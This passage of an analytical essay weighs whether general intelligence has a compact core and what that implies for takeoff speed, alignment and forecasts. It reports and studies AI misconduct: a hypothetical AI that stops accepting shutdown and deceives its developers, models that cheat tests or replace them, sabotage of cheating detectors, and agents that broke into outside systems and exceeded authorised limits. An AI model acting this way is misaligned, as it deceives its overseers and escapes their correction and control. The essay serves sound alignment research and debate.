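Byrnes associates Christiano with the objection that somebody would already have found such a profitable kind of AI. Byrnes's counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could have built a reactor before physicists understood the nucleus, but that leaves the question of why nobody had understood it sooner. He suggests that the next kind of AI may likewise depend on some piece of understanding that nobody can yet name.

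That is a reasonable defence of the possibility, but a discovery that depends on unknown science could be a long way off. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* called this "a big sigh of relief". They argued that people have short timelines only because LLMs succeeded, and that if LLMs stall, there is no compelling reason to expect a better method within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one.

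The best answer to this is that computation has become much cheaper. Another commenter estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a training run of this size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Until recently, somebody who had found the right algorithm couldn't have afforded to test it properly. The earlier decades of failure are therefore weaker evidence than the toy model suggests, and the next decade could be unusually productive. The commenter still put the chance of general AI within ten years at only about 20 per cent if LLM progress stalls. If training requires as much computation as evolution used, which the commenter considered less likely, cheap experiments won't help.

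### Whether weaker versions come first

In his reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt offered what he considered a stronger form of Christiano's objection. He argued that developers will have a worse version of a new kind of AI before they have the complete one. They will probably run it on far larger computers to make up for its inefficiency, and they may combine it with LLMs. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

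Byrnes answers that combining the new method with imitation would do more harm than good. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. Normally she would ask what he meant and learn from his answer. If a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, she would sound better informed but learn less. Greenblatt doesn't think LLMs work this way. Training on random computer programs makes them better at many other things, so they do more than repeat what they have seen. He also thinks developers would look for any way to use human data to get results sooner, even if the brain does nothing similar.

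The history of Go supports Greenblatt here. The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was a hybrid that had begun by imitating human games, and AlphaGo Zero appeared only the following year. Byrnes himself compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. As Greenblatt pointed out, this comparison implies that LLMs will be doing a substantial part of human work before the new kind of AI overtakes them, which is very different from a superintelligence appearing in a world much like today's.

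Byrnes also challenges his critics to name a bottleneck that would make takeoff gradual. It would have to slow takeoff without preventing impressive results and persist through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would. He adds that researchers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in about 100,000 neuroscience papers that will suddenly make sense once people understand in outline how the brain works.

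Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency. The first general system might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and he thinks removing that disadvantage would take years. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on twenty separate innovations. The first few might produce a general AI that is extremely expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and the rest might each be hard to find. Twenty innovations would fit into Byrnes's 30 person-years only if a single researcher could find each one in about eighteen months. Byrnes replied that a system missing essential parts of the algorithm wouldn't be impressive. That would be true if the algorithm needed all those parts before it could do anything impressive, but he hasn't shown that the brain works this way.

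### How fast AlphaZero improved

Both sides can cite data from Go. During one of AlphaGo Zero's training runs, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in around 25 hours, while its total training computation less than tripled. If general AI improved like this, nobody would have time to react.

Greenblatt thinks a single run is misleading because a developer would choose a different size of network for each level of play. He measures skill in standard deviations above the median player. A skilled player might be at 2, and a program far beyond the best human might be at 7.5. He estimates that getting from one to the other takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He expects slower progress for AIs that are matching top human experts, with each tenfold increase in computation adding only 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain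 of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

How long it would take to increase computation by these ratios depends on how much the first general AI uses. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If the first general AI uses all the computation its developers can afford, an increase of 30 to 300 times would take roughly two and a half to four years at that pace, and 40,000 times would take seven or eight. But if it runs on one graphics card, its developers could get a 300-fold increase right away by renting 300 cards.

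Byrnes's forecast of a sudden takeoff depends heavily on his forecast that training will take little compute. A short algorithm can still need a lot of compute, and AIXI is the most extreme example. Someone could therefore believe in a compact core, disagree with Byrnes about compute, and expect a takeoff that lasts most of a decade.

### Few large steps or many small ones

*Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes a sceptic who asks for a formal dataset of software projects, to show whether AI progress comes in larger lumps than progress in other software. Research on language models provides part of this data.

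Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, out of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated. They attribute a factor of 352 to replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, and a factor of 3.7 to a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. The other improvements they count add a combined factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms. On that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain, and the switch and the better balance together account for 88 per cent.

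Small improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured each change separately, the gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. A long list of modest improvements can therefore look more important than it is.

These results fit the belief that progress depends on a few simple ideas, but they have wide margins of error. The largest networks in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The two steps would still account for most of the progress if the measured difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale were wrong by 25 per cent in either direction. But LSTMs have received less tuning than transformers at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

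The largest step was also less sudden than a factor of 352 suggests. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It was a factor of about 8 at the lowest level of performance Gundlach and colleagues compared, 29 at a higher level, and, by extrapolation, 77 at 2017 budgets. Developers gained the rest of the 352 over the following years by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year on average, so a factor of 77 equals about six years of progress. Progress before the transformer may have been slower than this average, in which case the jump was worth more years. Still, the biggest known step in this field was probably smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counts as rare.

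Byrnes reads the record similarly. He argues that the three estimates of steady progress he collects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* agree only by coincidence. One wrongly counts the transformer's growing advantage as a series of new ideas. Another, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, probably counts some hardware improvements twice. The third measures the cost of running models, which falls largely because developers train small models to copy large ones. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training perhaps 10 times more efficient since 2018.

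As a check, Byrnes looks at Karpathy's nanochat, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 and cost $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to the hardware for 2.5 and better training text for 8. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

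Byrnes cares about this because it bears on an older debate about how fast AI takeoff will be. If researchers quickly get close to the best possible version of any new method, a new kind of AI should reach its full strength soon after it first works. If each method has a long tail of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find, takeoff should be slower. He thinks the history of LLMs is weak evidence for the first view. He adds that cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster.

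But his own figures are compatible with the second view. He accepts that tuning the code to its hardware can make an early, careless version of a program about 20 times faster. Combined with learning algorithms that are 10 times better, that gives a 200-fold improvement on a rough first version, and the tenfold improvement in algorithms took about eight years. A 200-fold improvement is well within the range Greenblatt estimates for going from a skilled Go player to a far superhuman one. Researchers who needed only a graphics card instead of a data centre could certainly work faster, but for Byrnes to be right, they would have to finish in two years at most.

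He also leaves out some improvements that others would count. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that reinforcement learning belongs in the total, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that hasn't had it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate for reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, that equates the benefit to using about ten times as much computation in initial training. Reasoning models are the best recent example of a simple idea that made a large difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributes it to these models. Even so, the idea didn't produce superintelligence within a few weeks or even a couple of years.

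MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing model. It finds an average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. According to one reader, the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily improve on them. The reader expects that the method would give much the same answer as earlier research if these models were left out.

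Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that the best ideas help only at large scale, which could make a takeoff more sudden. Small experiments would miss such ideas, and some might even make a small network worse. The missing algorithm could then already be in a paper that nobody found impressive, and capabilities could jump when a company tried it on a large cluster. Byrnes expects a different kind of jump, from an algorithm that needs only a graphics card. Such an algorithm should show its value in small experiments, which thousands of researchers can run.

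## From a compact core to alignment that fails

The sudden arrival of general AI would be much less frightening if it reliably did what its developers intended. Someone who believes in a compact core therefore needs a further argument to conclude that AI will probably end in catastrophe. Soares gave the best-known one in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from different premises.

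### Soares's argument

Soares starts from the idea that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about effective thinking. An AI will get better at strategy games, programming and weather forecasting if it tests its beliefs against evidence and plans several steps ahead. He thinks these lessons share a simple logical structure, so training on almost any hard task pushes an AI towards it. He calls this structure an "attractor well" because an AI that gets close enough will slide further in, and he calls that slide the sharp left turn.

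Learning to plan well doesn't determine what an AI plans for. The same skills would help it cure malaria or corner the world's supply of tin. Soares therefore calls the AI's aim a free parameter. He thinks AIs are drawn towards general planning skill, but that nothing comparable draws their aims towards what people want.

He also argues that an AI's growing skill will undermine the restraints its developers trained into it. An AI can do little to pursue any aim once it is switched off, so the better it gets at pursuing its aim, the more likely it is to notice that its habit of accepting shutdown is in the way, and to get round it.

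Soares illustrates this with a fictional developer called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds. The AI learns to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, to accept being removed from a game by certain characters, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as other questions, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training. OpenMind had trained it both to avoid wishful thinking and to accept shutdown. It still avoids wishful thinking, because doing so helps with any aim, but it stops accepting shutdown and deceives the staff when that is useful.

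Soares's main precedent is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use condoms. He said in advance that good answers to moral questions from an AI wouldn't reassure him. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say which levels. A later review, *Sharp Left Turn*, stresses that he is describing a mechanism, not just observing that abilities have generalised better than alignment so far. That reading is fair, but it leaves little to test except the premises, which makes them more important.

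### What a compact core contributes

Only part of this argument depends on a compact core.

| Claim | What a compact core adds | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities spread to many new fields together | Most of the support, since one mechanism serves them all | Training has to find the core |
| The aim is a free parameter | Very little | An AI can combine great skill with almost any aim |
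| Nothing draws the aim towards ours | Nothing | Training on human text and feedback doesn't do so reliably |
| Skill works against trained restraints | More skill | The AI cares enough about results to treat a restraint as an obstacle |

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) defends the claim about aims without requiring a core. Suppose an AI has learned from flawed training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When it later models a suspension bridge, the results won't make sense, and it can find the mistake and drop the habit. Now suppose training meant to make the AI nice has also taught it to like making people dependent on it. It may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any of its plans fail, so the AI has no particular reason to get rid of it.

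Even if general ability consisted of a thousand unrelated skills, an AI could improve every one of them by learning from failed predictions and broken programs, without its aims changing. People who hold the accumulation view therefore have some reason to worry about alignment too. But people also give AIs feedback about their aims. If a chatbot flatters its users too much, they complain and the developer retrains it. This works as long as people can see the problem and the AI hasn't learned to hide it.

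*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides Soares's forecast into three claims: that an AI's abilities will generalise to many fields, that the alignment techniques that used to work will fail when this happens, and that people won't be able to prevent the change or keep the AI aligned through it. The idea that intelligence has a core supports only the first claim. Krakovna and colleagues treat simultaneous or abrupt generalisation as optional, and suggest ways it could happen without the discovery of a core, for instance if developers gave an AI a lasting memory and its knowledge grew past some critical point.

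Suppose someone gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance, and each of the others a 70 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 34 per cent. If this person becomes certain of the first claim, that there is a core and that training will find it, the chance rises only to 49 per cent. The belief in a core makes a real difference, but someone whose estimate is above 90 per cent must also be very confident that alignment techniques will fail and that people will be unable to intervene.

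### A core that learns only from reward

Byrnes agrees with most alignment researchers that current LLMs are generally nice, and that this probably isn't a cover for a secret plan. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes their niceness to imitation. He says that when an LLM writes something that forms part of a skilful plan, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written it in similar circumstances.

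To support this figure, he gives a partly invented example of an LLM's chances of producing a difficult proof. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after the LLM learns to predict text, 1 per cent after training on feedback, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Getting from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30 per cent takes about 164 doublings, and learning to predict text accounts for 156 of them, or 95 per cent. This is slightly below 99 per cent, but most of the ability still comes from imitating people, and ordinary human decency comes with it.

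A brain-like AI wouldn't imitate anyone automatically. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that people who stand there get ice cream, but this gives her a reason to join the queue only if she already wants some. An AI that watched people being kind would learn how kindness works without wanting to be kind. Most people do pick up desires from those around them, but Byrnes thinks this is because of inborn social drives. A machine would lack these drives unless somebody built them in.

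Developers would build them into the reward function, the code that determines what the AI finds good or bad, but Byrnes says nobody knows what to write there. If a programming AI gets points for passing tests, it can replace the tests with ones that always pass. If people or other AIs reward it for behaving well, it may learn to avoid getting caught. He concludes that, without new alignment techniques, a brain-like AI that seems nice will almost certainly be pretending.

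The compact core matters less in this argument than in Soares's. It matters mainly because Byrnes expects a powerful AI that learns from reward alone. If developers also trained the AI to imitate human text, as Greenblatt expects, it would have another source of decent behaviour. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt added that many alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, should carry over to the new kind of AI.

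People who don't believe in a core can accept some of what Byrnes says. He thinks reinforcement learning is already making LLMs less trustworthy, because it rewards them for succeeding by any means, and that an LLM would need much more of it to become far more capable than people. His evidence is mostly a rough diagram and users' reports that recent models lie and cheat more. Later experiments support this concern better.

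### Why Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky

Byrnes gives three reasons for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. First, evolution shaped human desires indirectly, by selecting drives that then shaped what each person wanted, whereas programmers will be able to write an AI's drives directly. Second, he thinks a superintelligence could care about more than the distant results of its actions. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses her intelligence to be one, not to look for loopholes. Third, he thinks a wider range of AI desires would lead to good outcomes than Yudkowsky does. For example, an AI might want to hand power to some human institution and accept its decisions, which would make the AI's own view of the ideal future matter less.

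One commenter thought that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, and doubted that such preferences would last. A person who is disgusted by picking up insects might happily build something to do it for her, and an AI that refused to kill might build a successor that had no such objection. Byrnes answered that an AI could want the world to keep a certain property at all times, such as a particular person remaining in control, and would then want its successors to preserve that property too. This is a good answer if somebody can give the AI such a preference.

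Byrnes also guesses that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If he is right, kindness has a compact core too, which would undermine Yudkowsky's premise that intelligence has such a core and alignment doesn't. The problem would remain, because nobody has found this code and an AI can become capable without it.

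### Whether a sharp turn is likely

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI, so the human case is no evidence that AI will do the same. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. By this estimate, once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as their genes. AI developers have no similarly large source of progress left to tap, because they already spend most of their computation on the learning itself.

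He accepts that takeoff could still be fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather and improve their own training data. To show that alignment could still work if AIs do AI research, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He doesn't expect a disaster in any of the 88 pairs, although engineers may need to adjust some techniques. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He considers it riskier for AIs to refine their own data, since models get their values mostly from data.

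Pope suggests picking random pairs of an advance and an alignment technique, and measuring how much the advance interferes with the technique. This would be a good test of ordinary progress, because his eleven advances are improvements to familiar kinds of network, such as storing numbers in fewer bits or dividing training between more chips. Finding a compact core would be a much larger change, so even if the techniques kept working in all 88 cases, that would be only weak evidence that they would survive it.

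Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI development, but in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he argues that Pope leaves out part of what made people powerful. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones make sense and keep building on those. When Byrnes wrote the review, he thought publicly available AIs did very little of this, because what they worked out during a conversation didn't permanently change them. An AI that could keep building on its own ideas in this way would keep discovering options its programmers never considered. Even careful programmers might then be surprised by what it wanted, just as someone who gave people a taste for sweetness and novelty 100,000 years ago would be surprised by ice cream and video games.

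How dangerous this is depends largely on supervision. If people review each discovery as the AI makes it, they can give feedback on the new options before the AI acts on them. Byrnes doesn't expect this to last, because an AI can't run a company unless it can work things out for itself. *Foom & Doom 2* adds that an AI that has spent six months developing a business will know a great deal that its supervisor doesn't. Checking one decision in a thousand could then take almost as much work as repeating the whole project.

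Byrnes leans towards pessimism, and he expects people to waste whatever time they have during the transition. That waste would be just as worrying if AI had no compact core.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion from Soares. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train an LLM on human feedback, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. This part can give a low score as a precaution when the right score is uncertain. People also write about their values all the time, so LLMs learn about those values as part of learning about the world.

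Byrnes gives an example of this in his review. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he already opposes making one. An AI that had learned his preferences could apply them to technologies that neither he nor the AI yet understood.

The small scoring component may depend more on the large network than Millidge's argument suggests. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that scoring models favoured different values depending on which LLM they were built from. This difference was durable even when the source and amount of human feedback varied. So a small scoring component can work well because it draws on what the LLM has already learned, but it also inherits preferences from the LLM that nobody chose.

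Judging a plan is harder than judging an outcome. Anyone can see that a bridge collapse is bad, but it takes an engineer to see that a design will lead to one. An AI that searches for highly rated plans will also tend to find bad plans that the judge rates highly by mistake. If a judge approves one bad plan in a thousand, an AI that considers ten thousand bad plans will find about ten that pass. Millidge acknowledges this danger, especially when the AI is much more powerful than its judge.

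Millidge makes a good case that AIs will understand what people want. But OpenMind's AI understood this too, and he says he doesn't fully understand how to give an AI the right values.

### Whether a compact core would be easier to direct

A compact core could also make alignment easier, because small mechanisms are easier to understand. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by one equation, is an extreme example. Its aims come from a single visible part of that equation, the bracket that adds up its rewards. No one can point to a similar part among the billions of numbers in an LLM.

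Researchers have made some progress with LLMs anyway. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes how researchers can compare a network's internal activity in examples with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, and use the difference to turn the trait up or down. This gives them some control over the trait but doesn't fully explain it.

Soares supports this kind of work but thinks it would have to go much further to solve his problem. The tools would have to keep working on the difficult concepts of an AI that had been through the sharp left turn. The AI's design would also have to let someone direct it towards a chosen concept, and the tools would have to give that person enough understanding to do it. He doubts that any of these conditions would be met. He compares the developers to someone who scanned our ancestors' brains as they evolved, learned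 to read the visual cortex, and was then baffled when people began to think about abstract mathematics.

He is more encouraging about an idea of John Wentworth's, though he thinks it is probably wrong. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so even a very alien mind would share many of ours. If so, the regularities that make a compact core possible would also make an AI's thoughts easier to read.

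But programmers who found where an AI's aims go would still have to know what to put there. Soares gives the example of an AI meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has an exact definition, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, but the AI receives only images and other signals. If its programmers rewarded it for seeing diamonds, it might learn to produce convincing pictures of them.

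If the core is a short learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, reading it won't tell researchers what goals a particular AI has learned. A compact core would help alignment most if researchers understood it before anyone used it to train a powerful AI. Someone who finds it by trial and error may have no idea why it works, even though the program is short.

### How aims generalise in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have tested how far a change in an AI's behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave people, whereas the original model never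 did. On a wider set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The effect depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but didn't become broadly misaligned. It seems to have learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that harms people" only from the examples where the user hadn't asked for insecure code.

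Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. A model that became harmful in general needed a smaller change to its network to perform equally well in training. The networks that learned clock addition seem to have settled on a general rule for a similar reason.

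Anthropic looked for the same effect in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a signal that falsely reported success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew allowed such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of misalignment unrelated to those tasks. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, and its detectors were only 65 per cent as effective as a normal model's.

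Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in many tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, the same behaviour had a different effect when it didn't imply bad character.

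These results partly support Soares, because a small flaw in training can spoil an AI's aims far outside the area where it occurred. But they also count against him, because they suggest that an AI's aims are linked. If training tends to give a model one broad character, good examples should affect its behaviour as broadly as bad ones do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. They also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with the speech of villainous characters strongly controlled the misalignment.

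So aims may have attractor wells after all, but some of them are bad, and the training data determines which one a model falls into. Whether this is encouraging or alarming depends on whether developers can recognise and remove bad data. Qureshi notes that unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through subtle patterns in the training text, even after developers remove the obviously bad examples.

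It isn't clear how well good character survives further training. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose the aligned answer in about 75 per cent of test questions, compared with about 60 per cent for models trained on stories about misbehaving ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on as many about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third no such documents. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

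The stories had the expected effect on questions that closely resembled them, but a smaller one than in the earlier study. In more realistic conversations, both sets of stories left the model at least as well aligned as the copy that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, the average differences disappeared. On some tests, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved best. OpenAI suggests that these stories may have helped the model recognise alignment failures, but doesn't have a good explanation.

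This weakens both the hope that a little good text will keep an AI aligned through a lot of training for results and the fear that a little bad text will ruin it. The documents described what other AIs did, whereas Betley and Anthropic's researchers trained their models to misbehave, which may be why the effects spread further in their experiments. None of these experiments involved an AI that had suddenly become far more capable. Soares could fairly say that they therefore don't test his claim, but that would also mean they don't support it.

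### The failures of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. METR, which investigated the largest incident, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

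These incidents fit one part of Soares's argument quite well. The agents' skills worked on real targets, but the restraint that should have kept the agents away from those targets failed. The incidents also fit Byrnes's view that AIs trained for results will pursue a score in ways nobody intended.

The failures of real AI models look much less like the story of OpenMind, whose staff saw no sign of trouble until the AI's abilities took off. Real developers had been publishing evidence of cheating and deception for more than a year, and the failures grew more serious as the models became more capable. The developers noticed them, paused some of their work, and in one case held back a model. So far the failures have been gradual and visible, as people who expect slow progress had hoped, because such failures give developers something to fix.

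But people can count only the failures they notice. An AI that broke its limits and hid it well would leave the same record as one that had obeyed them. If the fixes that work on one model keep working on the next few, more capable models, Pope's expectation will look more plausible. If each gain in ability breaks the previous fix, developers will have reason to worry about Soares's mechanism, even if no single break is sharp.

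## How much of the link between short timelines and high risk the belief explains

People who expect general AI soon also tend to think it more dangerous. The belief that general intelligence is simple could lead them to both estimates, or an early date could itself add to the danger. The difference matters because a delay makes AI safer only if the date itself affects the risk.

### A common cause in numbers

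Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that general intelligence has a compact core. If it does, she puts the chance of early arrival at 60 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent. If it doesn't, she puts them at 30 and 10 per cent. In either case, she thinks the date of arrival doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. These numbers are made up to show how a common cause works. Across a thousand futures, they give the following counts.

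| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a compact core | 300, with 210 catastrophes | 200, with 140 catastrophes |
| Futures without one | 150, with 15 catastrophes | 350, with 35 catastrophes |
| All futures | 450, with 225 catastrophes (50 per cent) | 550, with 175 catastrophes (32 per cent) |

Catastrophe is 18 percentage points more likely in the early futures, although the date itself has no effect on the risk. The difference arises because two-thirds of the early futures have a core, compared with 36 per cent of the late ones.

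A second forecaster may have no opinion about the core but think that hurried developers make more mistakes. She could give the same figures as the first, putting the risk at 50 per cent if AI arrives early and 32 per cent if it arrives late. But they would disagree about a treaty that delayed general AI by several decades. The second forecaster thinks it would cut the risk from 50 to 32 per cent in any future where AI would otherwise have come early. The first thinks it wouldn't change the risk, which is 70 per cent if there is a core and 10 per cent if there isn't, whenever AI arrives.

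The first forecaster would still lower her overall estimate of catastrophe from 40 to 32 per cent if the early date passed without general AI and without any treaty. That would be evidence against a simple core of general intelligence.

Both effects can operate together. If late arrival also lowered the risk by 10 points, whether or not intelligence has a simple core, the gap between early and late futures would grow to 28 points. The common cause would account for 18 of them, or just under two-thirds. Byrnes accepts both effects. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that he would much rather AI came later, because researchers have so much alignment work left to do.

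Surveys instead measure how different people's estimates correlate. If people disagreed only about the chance of a core and shared the first forecaster's other numbers, every extra percentage point on early arrival would come with two extra points on catastrophe, and the correlation would be perfect. In reality, people disagree about those other numbers too. If belief in a core correlates at *a* with one estimate and at *b* with the other, and nothing else connects the two estimates, they correlate at *a* × *b*. Two fairly strong correlations of 0.5 therefore produce a correlation of only 0.25 between the estimates.

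### What surveys have found

The most direct recent survey of this link is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. In February 2026, 59 people gave estimates of both timelines and risk before a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. Their median date for general AI was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25 per cent. Those with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25. At that strength, differences in dates account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

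The link probably looks weaker at the meeting than it really is because of who attended. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects general AI to be far away is less likely to make a career of AI safety. Those who do probably have another reason to worry, such as a high estimate of the risk. The meeting would therefore have few people who expect AI late and think it harmless, and including more of them would make the link look stronger. Other samples have a similar bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly recruited from one newsletter and its posts on X, as having fairly short timelines and high estimates of catastrophe.

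The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament covered a much wider range of opinion. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) over four months in 2022, and the institute published the results in 2023. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070.

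Some of this apparently strong evidence for a direct effect of the date follows from the deadline in the question, because AI can't cause extinction by 2100 if it doesn't exist by then. Suppose someone gives general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 and thinks there is no danger this century otherwise. When told to assume that it arrives by 2070, she has to quadruple her estimate of the risk this century, even if she thinks early AI is no more dangerous than late AI.

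A follow-up project shows how much deadlines can matter. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

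The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90 per cent likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at intellectual work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed far more about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were closer for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, which the worried group thought 40 per cent likely and the sceptics 30 per cent.

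The sceptics therefore expect powerful AI this century but a slow transition from there to AI that runs the world. Belief in a compact core should have its largest effect on how long people expect that transition to take. Some sceptics also said that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people after AI could do most intellectual work, which sounds like the accumulation view. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found disagreements that have little to do with a core, including how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which might by itself lead to both shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk.

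Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to say that others exaggerate the risks and that someone can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves. For timelines, Field asked when people *should* build general AI, rather than when they will. Experts who saw AI as a tool wanted it sooner, so shorter preferred timelines went with lower concern about risk.

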